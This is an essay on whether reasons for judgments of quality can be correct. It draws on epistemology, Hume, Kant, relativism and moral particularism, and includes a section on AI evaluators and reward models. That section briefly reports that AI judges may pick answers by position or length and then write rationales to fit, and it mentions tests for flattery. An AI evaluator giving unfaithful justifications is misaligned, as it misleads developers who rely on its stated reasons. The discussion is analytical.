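# Can a Judgment of Helpfulness or Quality Have a Correct Justification?

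## What is a justification of a judgment of quality, and how can it fail?

A judgment of quality is a judgment of how good something is. A teacher marks one essay above another, a reader finds a story dull, or a customer thinks a reply condescending. People can usually give reasons for such judgments, and others dispute those reasons, sometimes while agreeing with the judgment. Philosophers have long asked whether such reasons can be right or wrong. They ask this about conduct in ethics and about beauty and art in aesthetics, while epistemology, the theory of knowledge, studies more generally what makes a belief justified. The question now matters in practice too, because the companies that build AI systems use some of them to judge the answers of others, and often have the judging systems write out their reasons.

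In the example used throughout, a job applicant asks for comments on a cover letter and gets two replies. Reply A is three plain sentences pointing out that the letter names the wrong company and buries the main experience. Reply B is five paragraphs of warm praise that don't mention the wrong company name. An evaluator, either a person or a program, reads both and prefers A "because it is more concise".

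The preference for A is the *verdict*, a judgment of how good something is, either overall or, as here, compared with something else. Most people would share it. But the reason the evaluator gives after "because" is length, even though the applicant was about to send a letter with the wrong company's name on it. One can accept the verdict and still think this reason is a poor explanation of why A is better.

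A *reason* here is a consideration that counts for or against a verdict. What it counts for depends on what sort of thing the verdict is, since to prefer A may be to believe that A is the better reply, to like it more, or to choose it. King's *Reasons, Normativity, and Value in Aesthetics* sorts views of aesthetic reasons by whether the reasons favour beliefs, feelings or actions, and finds reasons for feelings the least controversial. The distinction makes little difference for the cover letter, since the fact that A catches the wrong name is a reason to believe A is better, to like it more and to choose it.

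### The reason that supports and the reason that moves

A consideration can support a verdict without having produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason for the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, to introduce it. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The good reason still favours the tax, but it played no part in her decision. Philosophers call a consideration that favours an action a normative reason, and one that a person acts on a motivating reason. The *operative reason* for a verdict is the consideration that led the judge to it.

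An operative reason need not be true. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful, but she has not. Some philosophers say that he acted for a false reason, while others say that a falsehood can only be an apparent reason. The disagreement is partly about words, and "operative reason" here covers both cases.

A judge who sees two good reasons may act on only one. Someone may know that she will have no time to vacuum later and that vacuuming at dawn will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but vacuum at dawn for only one of those reasons. Similarly, the evaluator may have noticed that A is shorter and that A catches the wrong name, but based the decision on only one of these.

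The words "because it is more concise" are the evaluator's *stated reason* for the verdict. A stated reason may support the verdict, explain why the evaluator reached it, do both, or do neither.

### Having a justification and being justified

Epistemologists make a related distinction between there being good grounds for a belief and a person's holding it on good grounds. Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, trace the distinction to Roderick Firth in 1978 and give the standard account. A person has *propositional* justification for a belief when she has sufficient reasons to hold it, whether or not she does. Her belief has *doxastic* justification when she has sufficient reasons, holds the belief, and the belief is appropriately connected to those reasons. Most epistemologists think it is connected in this way when she bases it on them.

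Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, illustrates the standard view with two jurors at the trial of a Mr. Mansour. Both have followed the evidence closely, and it gives them good reason to think him guilty, which he is. Miss Knowit bases her belief in his guilt on the evidence, while Miss Not bases hers on his looking suspicious. Both women have a good justification for the belief, but only Miss Knowit uses it.

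The point about the jurors also applies to the cover letter. Two evaluators notice that only A catches the wrong company name, and both prefer A, one because it caught the error and the other because it came first on the page. Both have a good justification available for the preference, but on the standard view only the first evaluator's preference is justified. A third evaluator, who skimmed the letter and never noticed the company's name, is in a worse position than either, because the fact that favours A could be found but this evaluator does not have it as a reason.

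A judgment can be justified even if nobody states a justification for it. Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* leaves open whether a person with a justified belief can state a justification for it, or even knows that the belief is justified. An experienced editor who reads both replies with care and can only say that A is "just better" may therefore have a good verdict and no justification to offer. Conversely, an evaluator can offer an excellent justification for a verdict reached by tossing a coin.

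### Three conditions on a correct justification

When a judge does offer a justification, there are at least three things to check. On a natural first account, the justification is correct if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Truth: what the judge cites is true of the object.
2. Support: what the judge cites supports the verdict.
3. Operation: what the judge cites is what moved the judge.

Suppose the evaluator prefers A "because it corrects the applicant's spelling", when A doesn't correct any spelling. The verdict is still right, but the justification fails the truth condition, as anyone can see by rereading the reply.

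To meet the truth condition, a justification must rest on a fact, not just on a reasonable belief. Suppose the company changed its name last week, and the applicant knew this but the evaluator had no way of knowing. The name in the letter is then correct, and A's correction is a mistake. An evaluator who credits A with catching an error is reasoning sensibly from a false belief. Many philosophers would say that this evaluator has a *subjective* reason for the verdict, a belief that makes it reasonable, but lacks an *objective* reason, a fact that counts in its favour.

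Support fails most plainly when a true remark has no bearing on the verdict, as when the evaluator prefers A "because it has an odd number of sentences". The evaluator's actual reason, "more concise", is harder to assess. A is certainly more concise than B, and busy applicants often welcome brevity. But a reason may support a verdict without settling it. A joke's being funny is a reason to tell it, but if it will also embarrass someone, whether to tell it depends on which reason is stronger. The question is therefore how much of A's superiority lies in its brevity. Suppose Reply C is as short as A but consists of three sentences of empty praise and doesn't mention the wrong name. If brevity were what made A the better reply, C would be better than B by the same margin, which is hard to believe. So "more concise" easily meets the truth condition, but it is doubtful that it meets the support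 condition, at least as the whole reason.

In a failure of operation, the stated reason is good but played no part in the evaluator's choice. Suppose the evaluator says A is better "because it catches the wrong company name". This is true and strongly supports the verdict. But the evaluator chose A because it came first, and would have chosen B and praised its warmth if the replies had come in the other order.

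Conversely, a sound judgment can be reported badly. Perhaps the caught error did influence the evaluator, who noticed it at once because A is so short, and then carelessly reported this as "more concise". If the evaluator cared only about brevity, the report was accurate but the judgment was poor. The justification has the same wording in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it which one occurred.

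Philosophers disagree about whether a justification has to meet all three conditions, especially the operation condition. In *Aesthetic Rationality*, Gorodeisky and Marcus tie this condition closely to support. They argue that when we ask someone for her reasons, we are asking both why one should hold the view and why she does, and that a proper answer addresses both together. Someone who likes the film *North by Northwest* because Cary Grant reminds him of a favourite schoolteacher has explained his liking without showing that the film deserves it. On their account, an aesthetic judgment is justified only if the features that make the object worth liking are the ones that in fact explain the liking.

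In *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?*, Silva rejects the corresponding demand on beliefs. He draws an analogy with a moral case in which Jack feeds some starving children solely to extract mildly exploitative favours from them later. Jack's motive is bad, but feeding the children is still permissible, and we blame Jack rather than the act. Silva thinks we should treat the suspicious juror the same way. She deserves no credit for believing that Mansour is guilty, and she does not know that he is, but her belief may be justified. By the same reasoning, the evaluator who picked A for its position would hold a justified verdict but deserve no praise for it. Even if Silva is right about beliefs, a person who says "I prefer A because it catches the error" seems to be making a claim about herself as well as about A, and the claim about herself can be false.

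It is also doubtful that the three conditions are sufficient. Turri also describes Miss Improper, who knows of Mansour's motive, his threats, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints. She concludes from these facts that he is guilty, but only because she reads in tea leaves that such facts point to guilt. Her reasons are true, support her conclusion, and move her to draw it. Turri denies that her belief is justified, because she has used good reasons badly. Philosophers also disagree about what it takes for a reason to move a judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes causal theories, on which the reason must cause the belief in an appropriate way.

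### AI evaluators and reward models

The evaluator of the two replies could be a careers adviser or an *AI evaluator*, a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that scores or compares answers. Developers need such evaluators because much of what they want their models to do has no answer key. A simple program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it cannot check comments on a cover letter. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a series of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the traditional solution, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare many answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, which learns to predict what people prefer. The reward model then scores new answers from the model in training, and the training procedure adjusts that model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

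A conventional reward model is *scalar*, meaning that it outputs a single number. If it scores answer A above answer B, the developer learns that A won but not why. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* that such a score compresses a judgment with many dimensions into an opaque prediction. A *generative* reward model writes a *rationale*, the reasons for its verdict, before giving the verdict. DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models when it trained its V4 series. For tasks that are hard to verify, it uses a generative reward model guided by *rubrics*, which are written lists of criteria, and the network that learns to write the answers also judges them. The company reports that this took only a minimal set of human annotations.

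Developers also use AI evaluators to test finished models. Anthropic (2026) checks its Claude models for political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair asks for the same thing from opposite political sides, and another Claude model grades whether the two answers are similar in depth and quality. To test the honesty of one recent model, Anthropic had an AI model review about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery.

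People want these evaluators to give reasons partly because a bare verdict carries so little information. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the dominant way of training an evaluator to compare answers ("LLM" stands for large language model). Each example consists of a request, two answers and a label for the better one. The evaluator receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. If a person has also written down why one answer is better, this method does not use the explanation.

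Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, explain why matching the label is a weak check of an evaluator's reasoning. Bad reasoning seldom reaches the right answer to a mathematical problem, because there are usually so many possible answers, but a comparison has only two possible outcomes, so an evaluator with no sound grounds can guess correctly. In one of their examples, an AI evaluator compares two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution, declares both factually correct and picks the better one for its structure. Its choice matches the label, so it would get full credit, but the human critic had preferred that account because the other contained historical errors.

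Chen and colleagues break the evaluator's task into three decisions: which criteria matter, how the answers compare on each criterion, and how to combine those comparisons into a preference. In the cover letter example, an evaluator might choose accuracy, brevity and warmth, find A ahead on the first two and B on the third, and then have to decide how much B's warmth should count when it gets the company's name wrong. A label directly checks only the last of these decisions. Written reasons at least let someone examine the other two.

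Human reasons are useful for similar purposes. *RRC* (2026) draws on HelpSteer3, a collection of 40,500 human preferences, each with written feedback. Asking for reasons also seems to improve the verdicts. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites annotation studies in which people who had to explain their preferences weighed the answers more carefully.

The grounds of a verdict matter most when the verdict is used to train a model. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) note in *Opening LLM Judges* that an AI evaluator may favour the worse answer because of its position or length, and *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that training can amplify even small systematic biases in the scores. If one evaluator prefers A for its brevity and another prefers it for catching the error, their verdicts on this pair agree, so the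 model in training receives the same signal from both. Over many thousands of pairs, the first would teach the model to be brief and the second would teach it to find mistakes. The evaluators' rationales could reveal this difference early if they are *faithful*, meaning that they state the considerations that produced the verdicts. However, Chen and colleagues warn that an evaluator may pick its winner by length or style and then write supporting judgments to fit.

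## If taste is subjective, can a reason for a judgment of taste be wrong?

A reply that catches the wrong company name is better for doing so, even if nobody enjoys reading it. Judgments of wine, poems and faces seem different. Perhaps "this wine is bad" only reports that the speaker dislikes the wine, or expresses the dislike as a grimace would. If so, it seems that no reason the speaker gives, such as "because it tastes of leather", could be wrong.

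Even on the simplest version of this view, the drinker can be wrong about his reason. The wine may not taste of leather, or the host's rudeness may have put him off instead. The remaining doubt is whether a feature that does put someone off can ever be a poor reason for thinking badly of the wine. A man who likes *North by Northwest* because Cary Grant reminds him of a schoolteacher has correctly explained why he likes it. If taste is subjective, it is hard to see what more a good reason would require.

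Theories of taste differ over how much more we can require of a reason, and four kinds of error help to compare them. First, the drinker's reason may describe the wine falsely, which fails the truth condition. Second, it may be irrelevant, which fails the condition of operation or, more seriously, the condition of support. Third, it may be inconsistent with his other opinions, for instance if he praises another wine for the same taste and can point to no difference between the two. Fourth, it may fall short of a standard that does not depend on him, as when he condemns a wine that really is good.

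### Hume's wine tasters

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume considers the argument that feelings, unlike beliefs, can't be wrong. A belief can fail to match the facts it refers to, but a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand people may feel differently about the same object and all be right. Hume replies that hardly anyone sticks to this view. Ranking John Ogilby, a minor poet, level with Milton would sound as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. Hume concludes that we treat tastes as equal only when the works are nearly equal.

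His best-known argument uses a story from *Don Quixote*. Two kinsmen of Sancho Panza, Don Quixote's squire, taste wine from a cask. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them. But when the cask is emptied, there is an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

The key confirms the tasters' descriptions and suggests that their complaints probably came from the wine, not from a wish to seem expert. It does not show that a trace of leather makes wine worse, or that this wine was otherwise good, which was the larger part of both verdicts. A guest who enjoyed the hint of leather could admit that the kinsmen had finer palates than his and still disagree with them. Their palates were also imperfect, since each man missed the flavour the other caught.

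Hume compares finding the key in the wine barrel to finding a general rule of art, which we learn by noticing what pleases or displeases when we meet it on its own and in a strong dose. To correct a bad critic, we get him to accept such a rule using examples whose force he feels himself, then show him that the same quality is present, in a smaller amount, in the work he has misjudged. Hume thinks the critic must then conclude that the fault is his own. Many philosophers doubt that critics need general rules. Even if we grant the rules, a quality that displeases in a strong dose need not be a fault in a weak one. A spoonful of salt is disgusting, for example, but a pinch improves soup. The argument also fails with someone who enjoys even a strong taste of leather, because he would never accept a rule that counts it as a fault.

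Hume's reply depends on a claim about human nature. He grants that beauty is not a quality in objects, but he argues that some qualities in objects are naturally suited to please us. When they fail to please someone, something is usually wrong with that person. We do not trust a man with a fever to judge flavours or a man with jaundice to judge colours. We call the colour that a healthy eye sees in daylight an object's true colour, even if we think colour exists only in the mind.

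This gives a critic two further ways to be wrong. A critic can call something a fault when it pleases people who are in a fit state to judge. Hume says that if the parts of a poem that critics condemn turn out to please, they are not faults. A critic can also credit the pleasure to the wrong feature. Hume thinks the Italian poet Ariosto charms readers by his clear, forceful expression and his invention, despite his improbable plots and his jumble of the serious and the comic. A reader who loves Ariosto's poetry for its wild plots may therefore be right that it is good but wrong about why.

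Hume thinks few people are fit to judge a work, because a good critic needs good sense, delicacy, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. A critic without delicacy notices only the obvious qualities, one without practice is confused and hesitant, and one who hasn't compared works admires trivial beauties. A prejudiced critic judges a poem by his friendship or enmity with its author. Critics also need good sense to see how a work's parts fit together and serve its purpose, which for a speech is to persuade and for a history is to instruct. Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics who have all five traits.

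This may seem circular, as if good critics were those who admire good works and good works were those that good critics admire. Hume replies that whether someone has the marks of a good critic is a question of fact, open to argument like any other. That seems right about practice and prejudice, and about delicacy too if a hidden key can test for it. It is less clearly right about comparison, because to call the beauties a critic admires *trivial* is already to judge them.

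Hume thinks two kinds of disagreement remain that nobody can settle. One comes from temperament. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and some readers prefer concise writing while others prefer a rich, copious style. Hume calls such preferences innocent. The other comes from the customs of one's age and country, which make it hard to enjoy a play about unfamiliar manners. But Hume also thinks it is an error to approve of one style and condemn all the rest, and that a poem that presents cruelty without disapproval has a real flaw, whatever the poet's contemporaries thought. A reader can therefore say "I prefer it because it is concise" without blame, but may be mistaken in saying "it is bad because it is not concise".

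### Kant on the agreeable and the beautiful

Immanuel Kant would have denied that judgments about wine are a good model for judgments about poetry. His *Critique of Judgement* (1790) separates the agreeable, which pleases the senses, from the beautiful. A man who says that Canary wine is agreeable will readily accept the correction that it is agreeable *to him*. But Kant thinks it would be laughable to call a poem or a building "beautiful for me", because someone who calls a thing beautiful speaks for everyone. He demands that others agree and thinks they lack taste if they refuse, even though he doesn't predict that they will agree and often they don't.

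Kant also denies that anyone can prove a judgment of taste. If a poem leaves me cold, neither the praise of a hundred people nor a demonstration that it follows every rule of the famous critics will make me find it beautiful. A cook may list the ingredients of a dish and remind me that I like each one, but I still have to taste it. Other people's disagreement can give me reason to look again, but it cannot settle the matter for me, because a judgment of taste has to rest on my own pleasure in the object.

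These two points produce what Kant calls the antinomy of taste, a pair of principles that both seem true and seem to contradict each other:

- Thesis: judgments of taste do not rest on concepts, since otherwise we could settle them by proof.
- Antithesis: judgments of taste do rest on concepts, since otherwise we could not even quarrel about them, or claim that others ought to agree.

Kant's solution is that "concept" means something different in each claim. A *determinate* concept has definite marks that we can check an object against. Judgments of taste rest instead on an indeterminate concept, the idea of something beyond the senses that underlies both the object and the people who judge it. This idea gives us no knowledge of objects, so we can't use it to prove anything, but Kant thinks it entitles us to expect agreement. His solution removes the contradiction but doesn't help two people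 who are arguing over a particular poem, and he doesn't claim that it does.

Kant allows a good deal of error in people's reasons for their judgments of taste. Asked whether a palace is beautiful, one person complains about the vanity of the rich, and another says that the only things he liked in Paris were the cook-shops. Both may be sincere, but neither has answered the question, because they have told us whether they want such palaces to exist, not how this one looks. People can also mistake charm for beauty. In each case the pleasure or displeasure is real but has the wrong source, and on Kant's account, someone who judges an object's beauty by it makes a mistake. No such mistake is possible in judging whether something is agreeable.

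### Verdicts as expressions of feeling

Expressivists deny that a verdict of taste states any fact, even one about the speaker. Buekens (2009) compares "This is tasty!" with "Yummy!", which shows a feeling without asserting that one has it. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer held such a view about values in general. On Ayer's view, as Kölbel describes it in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), "Grace Kelly is prettier" expresses a preference that has no logical relations to any other, and two people who seem to be arguing about value are either arguing about a related fact or not really disagreeing.

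On Ayer's view, a reason for a judgment of taste can still be false. Someone who likes a face "because her eyes are green" may be wrong about the color of her eyes or about what caused the preference. But if two people have the facts right, and one admires a face for its symmetry while the other finds symmetry dull, neither is mistaken and neither has the better reason.

Simon Blackburn, a later expressivist, tries to account for more of how people ordinarily argue. He agrees that verdicts express attitudes, but holds that attitudes can conflict in ways much like logical contradiction, so someone who judges a film both good and not good is at fault. An expressivist like Blackburn can also explain what it means to call a reason irrelevant. "His looking like your teacher is no reason to admire the film" expresses disapproval of admiring films on that ground. The film-goer may share this disapproval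 once he thinks about it, and then he is wrong by his own standards. If he doesn't share it, his critics can still call his reason a bad one, but they will be expressing their own attitudes, not appealing to a standard independent of everyone's attitudes.

### Disagreement without fault

Many people think that two sides can disagree about taste and both be right. Kölbel calls this a *faultless disagreement*: one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. His example is Olivia, who believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity, who believes that Picasso is better. Both have studied the paintings and thought about them at length. A short argument seems to show that they cannot both be free of error:

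1. Olivia believes that Matisse is better, and Felicity believes that he is not.
2. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue.
3. If he is not better, Olivia believes something untrue.
4. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
5. So one of them has made a mistake.

Blackburn cannot avoid the argument just by refusing to call such judgments true or false. Kölbel restates the fourth step without the word "true", as the principle that it is a mistake to judge Matisse better if he is not, and the conclusion still follows.

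Olivia and Felicity would not disagree if each were talking only about her own preferences, just as two people do not disagree when one says "I am cold" and the other says "I am not". But Lasersohn (2005), in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, shows that this does not fit the way people talk. If John says "I'm a doctor" and Mary answers "No, I'm not a doctor", her "No" is bizarre. If he says "The chili is tasty" and she answers "No, it's not", her reply is natural, so she must be denying what he said. Supposing that both are talking about what their group likes does not help. If Mary has just been on a roller coaster and hated it, John can't convince her that it was fun by showing her a survey of what other people thought.

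Kölbel adds a case with only one person. On Monday I believe Matisse is better and also that I prefer him. By Wednesday, after looking at more paintings, I've changed my mind. I now think my first belief was false and my second was true, since I did prefer him on Monday. If both beliefs were about my preferences, I could not think this.

Kölbel and Lasersohn conclude that John and Mary contradict each other over a single claim, but that the claim is true relative to one person's taste and false relative to another's. Kölbel compares this to a tensed claim, which can be true at one time and false at another. He then revises the fourth step of the argument so that the mistake is to believe something untrue *from one's own perspective*, which neither Olivia nor Felicity need do.

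Relativism about taste still leaves room for many mistakes. Kölbel imagines Bob, who thinks Grace Kelly is prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. A photograph could show Bob that he is wrong by the standard of his own taste. Reasons can be wrong in the same way. If the claim that a chili is good is true only relative to a taste, then presumably so is the claim that its heat makes it good. Someone who enjoys a chili for its smokiness but says that its heat makes it good has given a reason that is wrong even relative to her own taste.

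John MacFarlane thinks one person's reason can be wrong by another person's taste. MacFarlane (2021), in *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*, restates a theory from his book *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), on which the accuracy of a claim depends on who is assessing it, not only on who made it. On this theory, if I called licorice tasty as a child and now find it disgusting, I was entitled to the claim then but should take it back now. If you call it tasty today, I can say you are wrong, while admitting that you have broken no rule and need not take anything back.

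Maria Baghramian and Annalisa Coliva object that two people who understood all this would call the dispute a draw. MacFarlane answers that people can stop arguing and still disagree, as neighbours do about climate change. He adds that arguments about taste often succeed by drawing attention to features of the object or comparing it with others. On his view, these arguments cultivate the other person's taste rather than uncover new facts. This gives reasons a modest use. *Disagreement Relativism and Doxastic Revision* argues that disagreement of this kind never rationally requires either side to revise its view. If I describe what I hear in a song, you may come to hear it too. If you don't, relativism gives no sense in which you *ought* to have, beyond my saying so.

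### Realism and response-dependence

Realists accept the argument against faultless disagreement and say that either Olivia or Felicity is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. This is hard to believe about everyday tastes. MacFarlane (2006) points out in *Relativism and Disagreement* that if deliciousness were a wholly objective property, the amount of disagreement about it would mean that most of us are "taste-blind", much as some people are colour-blind.

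Several realists soften the view by distinguishing a false belief from a culpable one. *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* (Hu, 2020) defends the position that one party believes something false although both have followed the rules for forming beliefs well. *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* (Schafer, 2011) argues that the kind of faultlessness found in these disputes is compatible with realism. Kölbel is puzzled by how Olivia or Felicity could still believe something false if both know all the relevant facts, understand the concepts and reason perfectly. He thinks the one who is wrong should at least have withheld judgment. His objection is stronger for licorice than for painting, because it is seldom plausible that anyone has noticed everything relevant about a painting.

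Hume's comparison with colour suggests a position in between, which philosophers now call *response-dependence*. On this view, a beautiful thing is one that would please suitable observers in suitable conditions. Beauty then depends on human responses in general, but no single response settles whether a thing is beautiful. I can be wrong about a painting because I am tired, inexperienced or jealous of the painter. A feature of the painting supports the verdict that it is beautiful if it helps to please suitable observers. How easily my reasons can be wrong therefore depends on who counts as suitable. If the only suitable observer is me as I am now, calling the painting beautiful just reports that I like it. If the suitable observers are Hume's good critics, my reasons are held to a demanding standard that I may never meet.

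The table sets out which errors in a justification each position allows.

| Position | False description | Irrelevance | Inconsistency | Failing a standard independent of the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts report the speaker's liking | Yes | Only if the feature did not cause the liking | Yes, about one's own likings | No |
| Expressivism (Ayer) | Yes | Only if the feature did not cause the feeling | No, verdicts have no logical relations | No |
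| Expressivism (Blackburn) | Yes | Yes, judged from someone's attitudes | Yes | No, though others may judge by their own attitudes |
| Relativism (Kölbel, Lasersohn, MacFarlane) | Yes | Yes, relative to a taste | Yes, within one perspective | No single standard; for MacFarlane each assessor applies their own |
| Kant on beauty | Yes | Yes, as when self-interest is the source of the pleasure | Yes, about the same object | Yes, but nobody can prove it |
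| Response-dependence (Hume) | Yes | Yes, if the feature does not affect suitable observers | Yes | Yes, the response of suitable observers |
| Realism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How much taste do people share?

Both Hume's standard and the complaint about taste-blindness depend on how far people's likings in fact agree. Psychologists have measured this. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used a method that Johannes Hönekopp introduced in 2006. People rate the same pictures twice. If some pictures get higher ratings from everybody, that variation reflects shared taste. If one person repeatedly rates a picture higher than others do, beyond any general tendency to give high ratings, that reflects private taste. The second round of ratings separates private taste from mere noise. The private share is then

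private variance ÷ (private variance + shared variance).

Hönekopp found that private and shared taste contributed about equally to judgments of faces. Leder and colleagues had 95 young women rate 100 male faces and 100 abstract artworks in two rounds a week apart. Among those who rated by their own taste, private taste accounted for 74% of the combined private and shared variance for artworks (1.342 private, 0.460 shared) and 36% for faces. Counting a general tendency to rate everything high or low as private taste raises these figures to 79% and 44%.

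The average correlation between two raters of the artworks was only about 0.2, yet Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, was 0.92. Alpha rises with the number of raters because individual quirks cancel out in a large average, so a high alpha doesn't mean that individual raters agree. Leder and colleagues also told half of the women to rate the pictures as *other people* would. These women's average ratings of the faces correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with those of the women who rated by their own taste. For the artworks the correlation was 0.64, so the women were much worse at judging what others like in abstract art.

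Edward Vessel and colleagues compared more kinds of object in 2018. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), people rated pictures and pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen. By both measures they agreed most about faces, then natural landscapes, and very little about buildings and artworks. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* gives agreement scores for still pictures in the same order: 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, about 0.39 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. The score measures how closely one person's ratings follow the average of everyone else's. Vessel suggests that people value similar features in faces and landscapes because judgments of them matter more in daily life.

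Newer work fits this pattern. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* reports that simple visual features can predict how beautiful a new viewer will find a film from moment to moment, but less well for the painterly *Loving Vincent* than for *Home*. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports that taste in voices is largely private too. In *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024) show that an average rating can hide disagreement. Two sets of four pictures had almost the same middling average for beauty, but most people were lukewarm about the first set (a bookshop, reeds, a farm and a house), while the second (a bull terrier, tacos, an abstract painting and a coral reef) tended to split people into admirers and detractors.

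These percentages do not measure how much of taste is objective. The raters in Vienna were not experts in art, and answered only about a third of a set of questions about it correctly. Hume would expect such people to disagree about abstract paintings, and would ask whether practised and unprejudiced critics disagree too. Widespread disagreement therefore does not prove that there is no standard.

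Agreement doesn't prove that people are right. Kant rejects the idea that a judgment of taste is correct just because many people happen to be made alike and so share it, because this would turn beauty into another kind of agreeableness. A shared response may also come from a shared prejudice. Hume expected his readers to agree with him that ranking John Bunyan level with the essayist Joseph Addison was as absurd as ranking Ogilby level with Milton, but few critics now would. If response-dependence is true, agreement is good evidence, but only when it comes from suitable observers in suitable conditions.

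Ratings also leave out the reasons. Sancho's kinsmen agreed that the wine was good but slightly spoiled. One tasted leather in it and the other tasted iron, and each missed what the other had noticed. Even if every guest had agreed with them, someone would still have had to empty the cask to show that there was leather in the wine. Showing that the leather was a fault would have required something other than what was in the cask.

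## Do moral reasons depend on general principles?

Hume would have appealed to a general rule to show that a trace of leather is a fault in wine. Moral philosophers disagree about whether reasons for judging actions need such rules. *Generalists* hold that moral reasons and verdicts depend on general principles, and *particularists* deny this. If someone says that an action is wrong because it breaks a promise, a generalist thinks the remark is correct only if some principle connects promise-breaking with wrongness. A particularist thinks the remark can be correct about this action whatever is true of other broken promises.

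This dispute is about the structure of morality, not which actions are right. Kant and Mill disagree about whether it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome, but Väyrynen (2011), in *Moral Particularism*, counts both as generalists because both think general principles capture the right thing to do.

### Standards and guides

A principle can serve as a *standard*, which explains why an action is right or wrong, or as a *guide*, which helps someone decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) compares this to the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" explains what counts as success, but "have a diversified portfolio" is more useful to an investor choosing shares today. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that maximizes happiness, but many of them treat this principle as a standard and expect people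 to live by simpler rules.

Particularists object to principles both as guides and as standards. David McNaughton calls them "at best useless and at worst a hindrance" as guides, and particularists worry that someone who follows a list of principles will overlook whatever is not on it. In *Reasons and Moral Principles*, Väyrynen (2018) replies that particularists have offered little evidence for this worry, and that a rule can guide people well precisely because it oversimplifies. How well rules guide people is partly a question for psychology. The dispute about standards is the one that bears on whether a reason can be correct, and most of the philosophical argument is about standards.

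A moral standard has to explain why actions are right or wrong, and some true generalizations don't. Nearly everyone accepts that two actions cannot differ morally unless they, or the worlds they occur in, also differ in some non-moral way. Philosophers call this the *supervenience* of the moral on the non-moral. It follows that if an action is right, any action exactly like it, in a world exactly like its own, is also right. Particularists can accept that generalization because it doesn't explain why the action is right. A complete description of the action would include irrelevant facts, such as that it took place east of Hollywood.

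Jonathan Dancy, the leading particularist, allows that morality may happen to show some patterns. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) he claims only that moral thought and judgment do not depend on a suitable supply of principles.

### From Ross's duties to Dancy's holism

Dancy's view grew out of a more moderate one. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross listed seven *prima facie duties*, including duties to keep promises and to improve oneself. Ross meant considerations that always count, even when weightier ones oppose them, although the Latin suggests something that only looks like a duty at first glance. If I miss our appointment to save a drowning child, I act rightly, but my promise to meet you still counted, and I may owe you an apology.

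Ross therefore accepted *contributory* principles, which state what always counts for or against an action. He did not think there were useful *overall* principles stating which actions are right once everything has been weighed, because weighing the duties in a given case takes judgment and no general rule fixes their weights.

Dancy thinks it also takes judgment to tell whether a feature counts at all, and in which direction. In *Moral Reasons* (1993) and again in 2004, he defends *holism about reasons*, the view that a feature that counts in favour in one case may count against, or not at all, in another. The opposing view, *atomism*, is that a feature that is a reason in one case is the same kind of reason wherever it occurs. Dancy challenges Ross's principle about promises in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, by asking what follows if I have promised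 not to keep my next three promises.

Dancy's clearest example comes from outside ethics. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if I believe I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe that it is blue and, Dancy argues, not even weak evidence that it is red. He sees no grounds for expecting moral reasons to work differently from reasons for belief.

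### The funny remark

The encyclopedia's survey of the debate illustrates holism with a funny remark. Over dinner with friends, the fact that a remark would be funny is a reason to make it. At the bedside of a friend with fresh stitches it is a reason to keep quiet, since laughing will hurt. Among strangers who don't speak the language it is no reason either way. Holists distinguish several ways in which the circumstances can matter:

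- An *enabler* is a background condition that lets a feature count as a reason without being a reason itself. Humour counts in favour of the remark only if the audience will appreciate it. But a receptive audience is no reason to make a dull remark.
- A *disabler* stops a feature from counting. If the remark is also offensive, its humour may be no reason at all to make it.
- An *intensifier* strengthens a reason, as when everyone at the table has become too solemn and a joke would help.
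- An *attenuator* weakens a reason without removing it, as when the guests have already heard six jokes.

Disabling a reason is different from outweighing it. When a joke's humour is outweighed by the embarrassment it causes, the humour may still count for something. A holist can say that cruelty disables the reason, so the humour of a really cruel joke doesn't count in its favour at all.

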